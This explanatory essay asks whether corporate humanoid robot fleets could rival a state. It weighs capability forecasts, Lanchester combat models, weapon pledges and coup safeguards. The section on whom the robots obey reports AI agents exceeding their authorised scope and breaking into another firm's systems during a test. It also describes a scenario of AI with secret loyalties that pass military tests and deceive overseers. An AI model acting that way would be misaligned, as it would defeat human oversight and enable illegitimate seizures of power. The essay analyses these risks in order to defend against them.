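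Cotra's 50 per cent probably includes scenarios that don't involve humanoids. She takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would skip them and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her figure is therefore not a forecast that robots of today's kind will be able to run the world's mines and factories by the mid-2030s.

The evidence on dexterity favours Cotra for now, since people controlling robot bodies can do many tasks that the software still can't, but Tesla's trouble with hands supports Lee's view on durability. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but this should change his view only a little because so many of the robots are used to greet visitors.

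A company that wanted to rival a state would need much less than self-sufficiency. It could buy chips and copper from the human economy, at least until the conflict began, and would only need to rely on so few people that it could find enough loyal ones. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would become very important. Lee doubts it will fall to thousands soon, but he agrees that AI could direct willing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replaced them. Both views therefore imply that a dangerous corporate fleet could arrive before self-sufficient AI.

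### Self-repair and jamming

Forecasts for self-repair are lacking because makers don't publish how often their robots break down, so there is no trend to extend. Cotra's forecast gives a rough limit, because AI that sustained itself with robots would also have to repair them. Anyone who gives that outcome a 50 per cent chance by a certain year must give robots that can repair robots at least the same chance by then. Lee's scepticism doesn't imply that self-repair is far off. He could expect robots to replace one another's hands in 2032 and still think a world without human workers was 50 years away.

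The public forecasts closest to the jamming threshold are about numbers of military robots. Metaculus forecasters give a 25 per cent chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy a million uncrewed ground vehicles in one calendar year before 2031. They give a 40 per cent chance that some country's armed forces will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone by then. Large orders would fund better autonomy, but teleoperated robots would count towards both totals, so neither forecast shows when robots could work without a link.

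Drones can already finish an attack under jamming. A robot that patrols a mapped site may need only software, cameras and a local computer to keep working under jamming for three days, which could plausibly happen before 2030. Policing an unfamiliar city without communications requires the same general competence as the thresholds for dexterity and working without operators, so robots are very unlikely to manage it before they cross those two.

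### How well forecasters have done

A large majority of the experts in Pew Research Center's *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025* (2014) expected major advances within a decade. A common prediction was that AI and robotics would be "integrated into nearly every aspect of most people's daily lives". The experts were largely right about AI, which people now use on their phones and at work, but much less so about robots, since most households still have at most a robot vacuum cleaner.

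More recent experts have often been too cautious about AI software. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, it asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. An earlier round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also found that experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

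The institute's best-known forecast gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. That forecast covers only work that is mainly non-physical, so it doesn't help predict progress in robotics.

Forecasters have underestimated the money and output in robotics too. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* admits that the annual report had expected investment in humanoids to trail off. Investment roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 in 2026. If the bank meant sales by Chinese makers, those sales had almost certainly passed that number by the end of September.

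Sceptics have done better at predicting how useful the robots would be. State of AI still says its doubts about deployment may prove right, and Interact Analysis found that real-world use grew by only 10 per cent in the year that production rose tenfold. Companies may therefore make more robots than forecast, but the robots may take longer than forecast to do the work expected of them.

Brooks has the longest public record of predictions about robots, and he has scored it himself. He correctly doubted that robots would help elderly people out of bed or carry parcels through the front door by 2028. But most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. Someone who predicted that nothing would ever change could also score well this way. He does report that he wrongly expected more research money for robots that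 care for the elderly, and cities to ban human drivers from some streets.

### What faster AI research could bring forward

All these dates could move if AI takes over AI research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson describes a jump from perhaps 1,000 top human researchers to millions of automated ones, which would speed up progress in military and other fields. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and do most office work by 2028.

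Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, who helped write that scenario, are good forecasters, but they have overestimated the kind of progress that a rapid robot build-up depends on. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they came 16th and 41st among 413 people in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. Both did worst on a benchmark of AI research tasks, where they had expected faster progress than happened.

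Faster research would most help robots work without human operators and under jamming, because a company can send better software to a whole fleet in a day. It would help dexterity nearly as much if software is the main limit, but a shortage of good training data could slow progress. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) argues that the speed of future advances depends on high-quality data as well as on better models and simulation. AI could build better simulators and learn from fewer examples, but simulated skills, such as gripping a wet glass, would still have to be tested on real robots. If robot hands need new touch sensors, factories would also have to make them.

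Testing limits self-repair more. A fleet whose robots could not mend one another would need an average of about 4,600 hours between failures to pass the 30-day test. To be 95 per cent confident of that average, a company would have to see no failures in about 13,800 hours of operation:

hours needed = −ln(0.05) × 4,600 ≈ 13,800

A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would finish this test in nine days, so random failures are quick to measure. Wear takes longer to measure because a gear that lasts a year will look perfect in a nine-day test, and using ten thousand robots instead of a hundred would not reveal the problem any sooner. Engineers can age parts faster by running them hotter or under heavier loads, but then they have to show that the parts fail in the same way in normal use.

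Manufacturing has the firmest limits. Denain and Rivière write that production would take time to catch up "even if capabilities jumped overnight". Kokotajlo guesses this would take about a year with superintelligent AI in charge. Together with Epoch's estimates, his guess suggests a delay of one to three years between developing robots that can do most manual work and producing them in the millions.

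Brooks expects far longer delays. He points out that technologies such as electrification and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. His argument is a fair warning to investors, but it applies less to the use of force, because a company could threaten a small country with 131,000 robots even if the rest of the economy had hardly changed.

### The chance of any AI-enabled coup

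Nobody seems to have published a probability that a company's robots will defeat a government. The closest figure is Davidson's rough estimate, as reported by the podcast's host, of a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent without AI. A 10 per cent chance spread evenly over 30 years is about one in 300 each year, but Davidson expects the danger to be greatest after AI becomes extremely powerful and before governments learn to control it.

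The estimate covers every route to such a coup. A president could order a robot army to obey him personally, someone could secretly make a military's AI loyal to them, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself. Davidson considers heads of state the main threat when the machines are openly loyal. Most of these routes need no corporate robots, so the chance of a coup by a corporate fleet must be lower than his total, probably much lower. His estimate is a guess about 30 years of politics and is too rough to split by route.

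## Which threshold would most change the balance

A company that wanted to rival a state would need some of all five capabilities, but progress on one could help it much more than progress on another. Which one would help most depends on what its fleet already has and what the government can send against it. It also depends on the robots' weapons and whom the robots obey, which the five thresholds don't cover.

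### A model of usable robots

No published model seems to compare the five thresholds, so the one below is this reference's own. It multiplies the size of a fleet by four shares, each between 0 and 1:

usable robots = fleet × availability × share of needed tasks they can do × share running without people × share still working when jammed

Suppose a company owns a million robots and 75 per cent are available. They can do a tenth of the tasks the company needs, 90 per cent of them run without people, and a fifth keep working under jamming:

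1,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 13,500

A second company has the same number of robots, with the same availability and resistance to jamming. Its robots can do half the tasks, but only 5 per cent of them run without people, which leaves 3,750 usable robots. These values are invented to show how the model works.

| Change | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,500 | 3,750 |
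| Share of tasks rises to 0.80 | 108,000 | 6,000 |
| Share running without people rises to 0.90 | Already there | 67,500 |
| Share working under jamming rises to 0.80 | 54,000 | 15,000 |
| Fleet doubles | 27,000 | 7,500 |
| Availability rises to 0.95 | 17,100 | 4,750 |

The first company gains most from dexterity and the second from autonomy, because those are their lowest shares. Raising a share from *f* to 1 multiplies the result by 1 ÷ *f*. Raising a share of 0.05 can therefore increase the total up to twentyfold, while raising an availability of 0.75 can add a third at most. Fleet size has no such ceiling, but the first company would need eight million robots to gain as much as it would from better dexterity.

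A government would also look for whatever most limited the fleet. It would arrest the operators if the fleet needed many of them, and jam the robots' signals if they depended on radio.

The model's main weakness is that it treats the factors as independent. A robot that needs a remote operator usually also stops when a jammer cuts the link, so the two problems tend to occur in the same robots. If all the first company's jam-resistant robots also ran without people, it would have 15,000 usable robots, but if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, it would have 7,500. The model also treats tasks as interchangeable, but robots that could do 80 per cent of police work might still be unable to control a city if they couldn't detain anyone.

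Dexterity and autonomy are especially hard to separate. A humanoid might do half the tasks with an operator's help but only a tenth alone. An analyst could model it as a clumsy robot that needs no operator or as a capable one that needs one, and the two choices would produce different rankings. In both cases, the robot lacks software that can do unfamiliar manual work unaided.

### Numbers against quality

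The usable robots would still have to face soldiers. The best-known formula for weighing numbers against quality comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War. He imagined two forces that fire aimed shots at each other until one has nobody left. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows how the result follows. If each of *R* robots puts *r* soldiers out of action per hour, and each of *S* soldiers destroys *s* robots per hour, then:

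soldiers lost per hour = *r* × *R*

robots lost per hour = *s* × *S*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives:

*r* × *R*² − *s* × *S*² = constant

If the constant is positive, the number of soldiers can fall to zero but the number of robots can't, so the robots win. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. In MacKay's example, a side with twice as many units, each a third as effective, still wins because 2² is more than 3.

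Suppose the first company's robots met an army of 100,000 soldiers. The table shows how effective each robot would have to be, compared with a soldier, for an even fight.

| Usable robots | Square law | Exponent of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 55 times | 4.1 times |
| 27,000 | 14 times | 2.5 times |
| 54,000 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 108,000 | 0.86 times | 0.95 times |

The last column is there because, as MacKay notes, the square law doesn't fit historical data very well. He reports that Hartley's analysis of many battles implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. At 0.7, quality matters more than numbers. He adds that the best-fitting exponents vary so widely that such formulas are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

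*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews two of the most studied cases. For the 1945 American landing on Iwo Jima, the square law explains over 99 per cent of the variation in troop numbers, but two rival laws also explain more than 90 per cent. The basic laws fail for the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such failures to the large role of chance in combat.

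The square law also assumes that everyone fights at once. MacKay calculates that a force that fights in *N* equal parts, one after another, keeps only 1/*N* of its strength. This would be a serious problem for a company trying to control a country, because its robots would have to spread out to where people live. If it divided 100,000 robots equally among 100 towns, slightly more than 10,000 soldiers of equal quality could in theory destroy them all by attacking one garrison at a time. The robots could avoid this by gathering in one place, but they would then abandon the other towns, and they would need communications that worked under jamming.

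Better weapons can also weaken the advantage of numbers. MacKay shows that a small, technologically superior force facing a crowd of targets can do much better at first than the square law predicts, because it never has to search for something to shoot at. A government with aircraft and guided missiles could be in that position against a mass of humanoids. Attack drones also fit the law poorly, because each one destroys itself when it hits.

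### The case for each threshold

Better dexterity improves three terms of the model, because robots with better manual skills can search more houses, repair one another and work in the factories that build them. Suppose an advance raised the first company's share of tasks from 0.10 to 0.50, its availability to 0.90 and its fleet to 1.5 million. It would then have 121,500 usable robots, compared with 67,500 if only the share of tasks had risen. Dexterity matters least for work that drones and wheeled robots can do without hands.

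The argument for autonomy is that it could remove the need for human consent. More robots, or better ones, give a company more force, but the operators can still refuse to use it, and other people can refuse to cooperate. On AXRP, Davidson recalled a military coup in Ghana that led to such widespread discontent with the new government that power returned to a more democratic one. The plotters had the weapons but needed the rest of society to make the country work. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. Forethought adds that a ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him seize power.

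A company could run its robots without remote operators and still depend on electricians, dockers and clerks. The political benefit of autonomy therefore also depends on whether robots are dexterous enough to do those jobs.

Jamming resistance is arguably the threshold most able to decide the outcome alone, because if no robots work when jammed, the company has no usable force, however large its fleet. The state could jam the fleet within hours, whereas stopping a factory or wearing out the robots would take weeks. But until the jammers were in place, the first company would have 67,500 usable robots instead of 13,500, and a coup might be over by then.

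Manufacturing provides numbers, which add most to fighting strength under the square law. It also lets a company replace its losses, which Lanchester's basic equations don't account for. But making many robots that can't do the work adds little, as the first company's figures show. Manufacturing is also the easiest capability for a government to see and interrupt, because factories are large and need parts from elsewhere.

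Self-repair could easily become the scarcest factor in a conflict that lasted months. It looks unimportant in the table only because the table describes a single day. The robot in the earlier maintenance example, which broke down every 500 hours on average, was available 76 per cent of the time with technicians. If it ran whenever it wasn't charging and nobody repaired it, its availability would fall to about 25 per cent after 30 days and 2.5 per cent after 90. The first company would have about 4,500 usable robots after a month and 450 after three.

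### A site, a capital and a country

A company holding a single site could choose conditions that suited its robots. It could lay cables, employ loyal operators behind the fence and give the robots a narrow job. If it had 1,000 robots that could do half the tasks, and 90 per cent resisted jamming, it would have:

1,000 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1 × 0.90 = about 340 usable robots

A few hundred robots might hold out against a county's police. Resistance to jamming would probably help a fleet of that size most, since it would force the government to send people instead of disabling the robots from outside. Full human dexterity, mass production and self-repair would hardly matter, and they would not change the final outcome much because the army could still intervene.

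Autonomy is probably the most important threshold for seizing a capital, because the attempt depends on surprise and every operator who has to know about it might warn somebody. Small drones already have all the dexterity needed to attack an official. The robots would not need to last long enough for repair to matter, and some coups have needed only a few battalions, which have far fewer soldiers than a large corporate fleet would have robots. Keeping a capital of one million people would demand more of the robots, because the 10,000 or so required would have to search homes, guard prisoners and deal with crowds.

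Controlling a whole country depends even more on robots' hands. In a country of five million, the two yardsticks for force size are 14,000 and 100,000. The first company's 13,500 usable robots fall just short of the lower yardstick. Better dexterity would raise that number to 108,000, above the higher yardstick, while better jamming resistance would raise it only to 54,000. On these assumptions, dexterity would change the balance most in a small country.

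Manufacturing becomes the main limit in a very large country. Controlling the United States would take between about 950,000 and 6.8 million usable robots. Even with its robots' improved dexterity, the first company would need to own about 9 million robots to have the lower number usable, and 63 million to have the higher.

Software that let the robots of late 2026 do unfamiliar manual work unaided would probably change the balance more than any other single advance. It would improve their dexterity and autonomy and make repair and manufacture easier. It would not let a company defeat an army, and it would be much less useful if the robots stopped whenever the government jammed them.

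### States can have robots too

The main objection is that governments can buy or build the same machines. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* describes several startups that want to build robot armies with the U.S. Defense Department, and the American military is testing four-legged robots for reconnaissance. If a company and a state both double their usable robots, neither gains an advantage under Lanchester's law, because the ratio between them stays the same. A threshold therefore changes the balance only if the company keeps a lead or controls something the state can't get.

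A head start could matter a great deal while production is growing quickly. If both fleets started equally small and doubled every six months, but the state began a year later, the state would always have a quarter as many robots as the company. Under the square law, its fleet would have a sixteenth of the strength. But the state also has soldiers, aircraft and missiles, and it can buy robots from the company's rivals or seize the company's factories.

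A head start in robots alone would probably not be enough against a major military power. Forethought is concerned about a much larger lead, in which one AI project does more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A government could then buy every robot on the market and still face weapons it didn't understand. No humanoid maker had such a lead over the others in 2026. AgiBot and Unitree had similar market shares, and several companies sold comparable machines. Whether AI will ever give one firm such a lead depends more on AI research than on robots.

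Small states are in a weaker position. A country without its own robot industry might have to buy robots from a foreign company, and its small army might take years to adapt. Its best protection against a corporate fleet could be an ally with a larger army.

Governments can also restrict who may supply robots. In July 2026, the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. A robot counts as foreign-made unless domestic components make up more than 65 per cent of its cost, a share that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. The policy is meant to make the country independent of Chinese suppliers, which would help its military in a war with China. But it also pushes American makers to build a supply chain at home, and China could then no longer stop an American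 corporate fleet by withholding parts.

Buying robots creates a further problem if the state depends on the maker's software, because a fleet the army has paid for could then strengthen the company instead of counterbalancing it. The objection is persuasive only if the state controls the robots it owns.

### Weapons

An unarmed fleet can obstruct police and build things, but it can't fight an army. In an October 2022 letter, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software behind them, or help others to do so. I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) contains the full letter. The companies also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization. They were responding to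 people who had publicly attached makeshift weapons to robots they had bought. The letter exempts existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge is a useful norm, and Unitree's signature matters because it is one of the two largest humanoid makers. But the pledge is voluntary, and nobody inspects for compliance or penalizes violations. Tesla, Figure, AgiBot and UBTECH were not among the original signatories. Michigan Tech's *leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) notes that, within two months, another Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone. The signatories conceded that their promise was not enough and asked governments to prohibit misuse.

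Dexterity makes such a pledge harder to rely on. A drone or four-legged robot usually needs a special mount and electronics to fire a gun, and an inspector can look for them. A humanoid that could use any tool designed for people could fire an ordinary rifle. The maker would need to change only the software, so inspectors would have to check for stocks of weapons as well as modified robots.

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, openly wants to build humanoids for combat. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Koetsier, in *Terminator?*, that robots should be the "first body in" when soldiers enter an unknown building, and that they would have to be armed. The robot would decide how to move, but people would decide where it went and what it shot. He suggested that the United States could prevent many wars by showing that it had 100,000 working robots.

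The company is far from that number. It had deployed about ten humanoids, according to the Wall Street Journal report, and its factory could make 300 to 500 a year. Pathak had earlier aimed for 10,000 by the end of 2026. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that its robot failed to load mortar shells in 15 minutes during a demonstration in July. Foundation said it had sent two robots to Ukraine for testing, but a journalist who travelled with the team said they never crossed the border, and a Ukrainian defence technology organisation said no demonstration took place.

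Many reports also credit Foundation with a $24 million Pentagon contract. Focal News found no such contract in federal records, which list only $3.22 million in contracts for Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics. UA.News' *Foundation missed salaries as CEO borrowed $4.6m* (2026) cites CNBC as saying the $24 million refers to contracts held by Boardwalk, which doesn't fully agree with Focal News' account. In November 2026, Mint's *After missing salary, employees at Indian-origin CEO's robotic soldier startup* reported that employees had not received their October salaries and had lost their health benefits.

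Giuseppe Loianno, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Focal News that the technology is a decade or more behind what the market expects. A former Marine who watched a video of the mortar demonstration saw no need for a humanoid, because an automatic gun turret could do the job. Many tasks in defending a site don't require a humanoid either. A company could deploy fixed guns or armed drones long before it had a useful robot soldier, so a ban that covered only humanoids would miss the weapons most likely to matter first.

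### Whom the robots obey

A company's fleet is useful to its chief executive only if he can command it. In an ordinary company, the board can dismiss him and engineers can refuse to change the software. These checks may be weak in a new firm. CNBC's sources said that Pathak was Foundation's only director and owned most of its shares, which worried potential investors. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorised scope and broke into another company's systems during a test, so even an owner can't assume that AI-controlled robots would obey him.

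Forethought warns that AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve one institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive might replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him. He could then tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually some of those systems could help design robots for the army. The robots would follow ordinary orders and pass the army's tests until the executive told them to act against the government.

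Secret loyalties could change the balance more than any of the five thresholds, because each robot that changed sides would strengthen the company and weaken the state. Suppose the state had 100,000 robots and the company had 20,000 of equal quality. Under the square law, the state would be 25 times as strong. If half the state's robots secretly obeyed the company, it would command 70,000 and the state only 50,000. Davidson suggested that even a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that robots should stand still when they are unsure who is in charge could therefore help a plotter, even though it seems cautious.

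He also sees large obstacles. The company would have to hide the loyalty from its own staff, the army's testers and anyone who examined a stored copy of the AI years later with better tools. He thinks today's AI systems are too unreliable for that. The army would also use hundreds of different systems to control its equipment, not one model copied into every robot, and it would look for sabotage because it already worries about foreign spies. A president who openly demanded obedience would not risk discovery.

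Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested another reason for hope. A company that could train an AI to hide its goals from everyone else should worry that the AI was hiding goals from the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could have much better tests than outsiders and might be confident that the AI had learned to deceive only the outsiders. But he conceded that a company worried about losing control would be slower to put its AI into weapons, which would make a coup harder.

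### Safeguards

Forethought proposes several rules that would make corporate or military robots harder to use in a coup. Armies should send orders through several officials, or require several senior officers to approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. AI developers should train their systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and outside auditors should be able to examine the models, their training data and ideally the code that produced them. Security should be strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Forethought would also bar private companies from using advanced AI to develop weapons without substantial government oversight, which would restrict a corporate fleet more directly than the other rules.

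The report also recommends buying military AI from several independent companies. If five companies supplied equal shares of the 100,000 state robots in the example, one disloyal company would control only 20,000 of them. With its own 20,000, it would have 40,000 robots against the state's 80,000, and the state would be four times as strong under the square law. With only two suppliers, the disloyal company would win. But suppliers are not independent if they all use the same company's AI to design their robots, because one hidden flaw could affect all of them.

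Several suppliers would cost more and be harder to coordinate than one, and requiring several approvals could delay a robot's response in battle. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that some people will seize power only if an easy opportunity arises, so even removable safeguards could prevent coups.

The protections that matter most against a corporate fleet are those the company can't cancel by itself. A chief executive who controls the board can quickly drop an internal rule or a voluntary pledge, but he can't change the terms of a government licence, remove an inspector from his factory or make the army buy all its robots from him.
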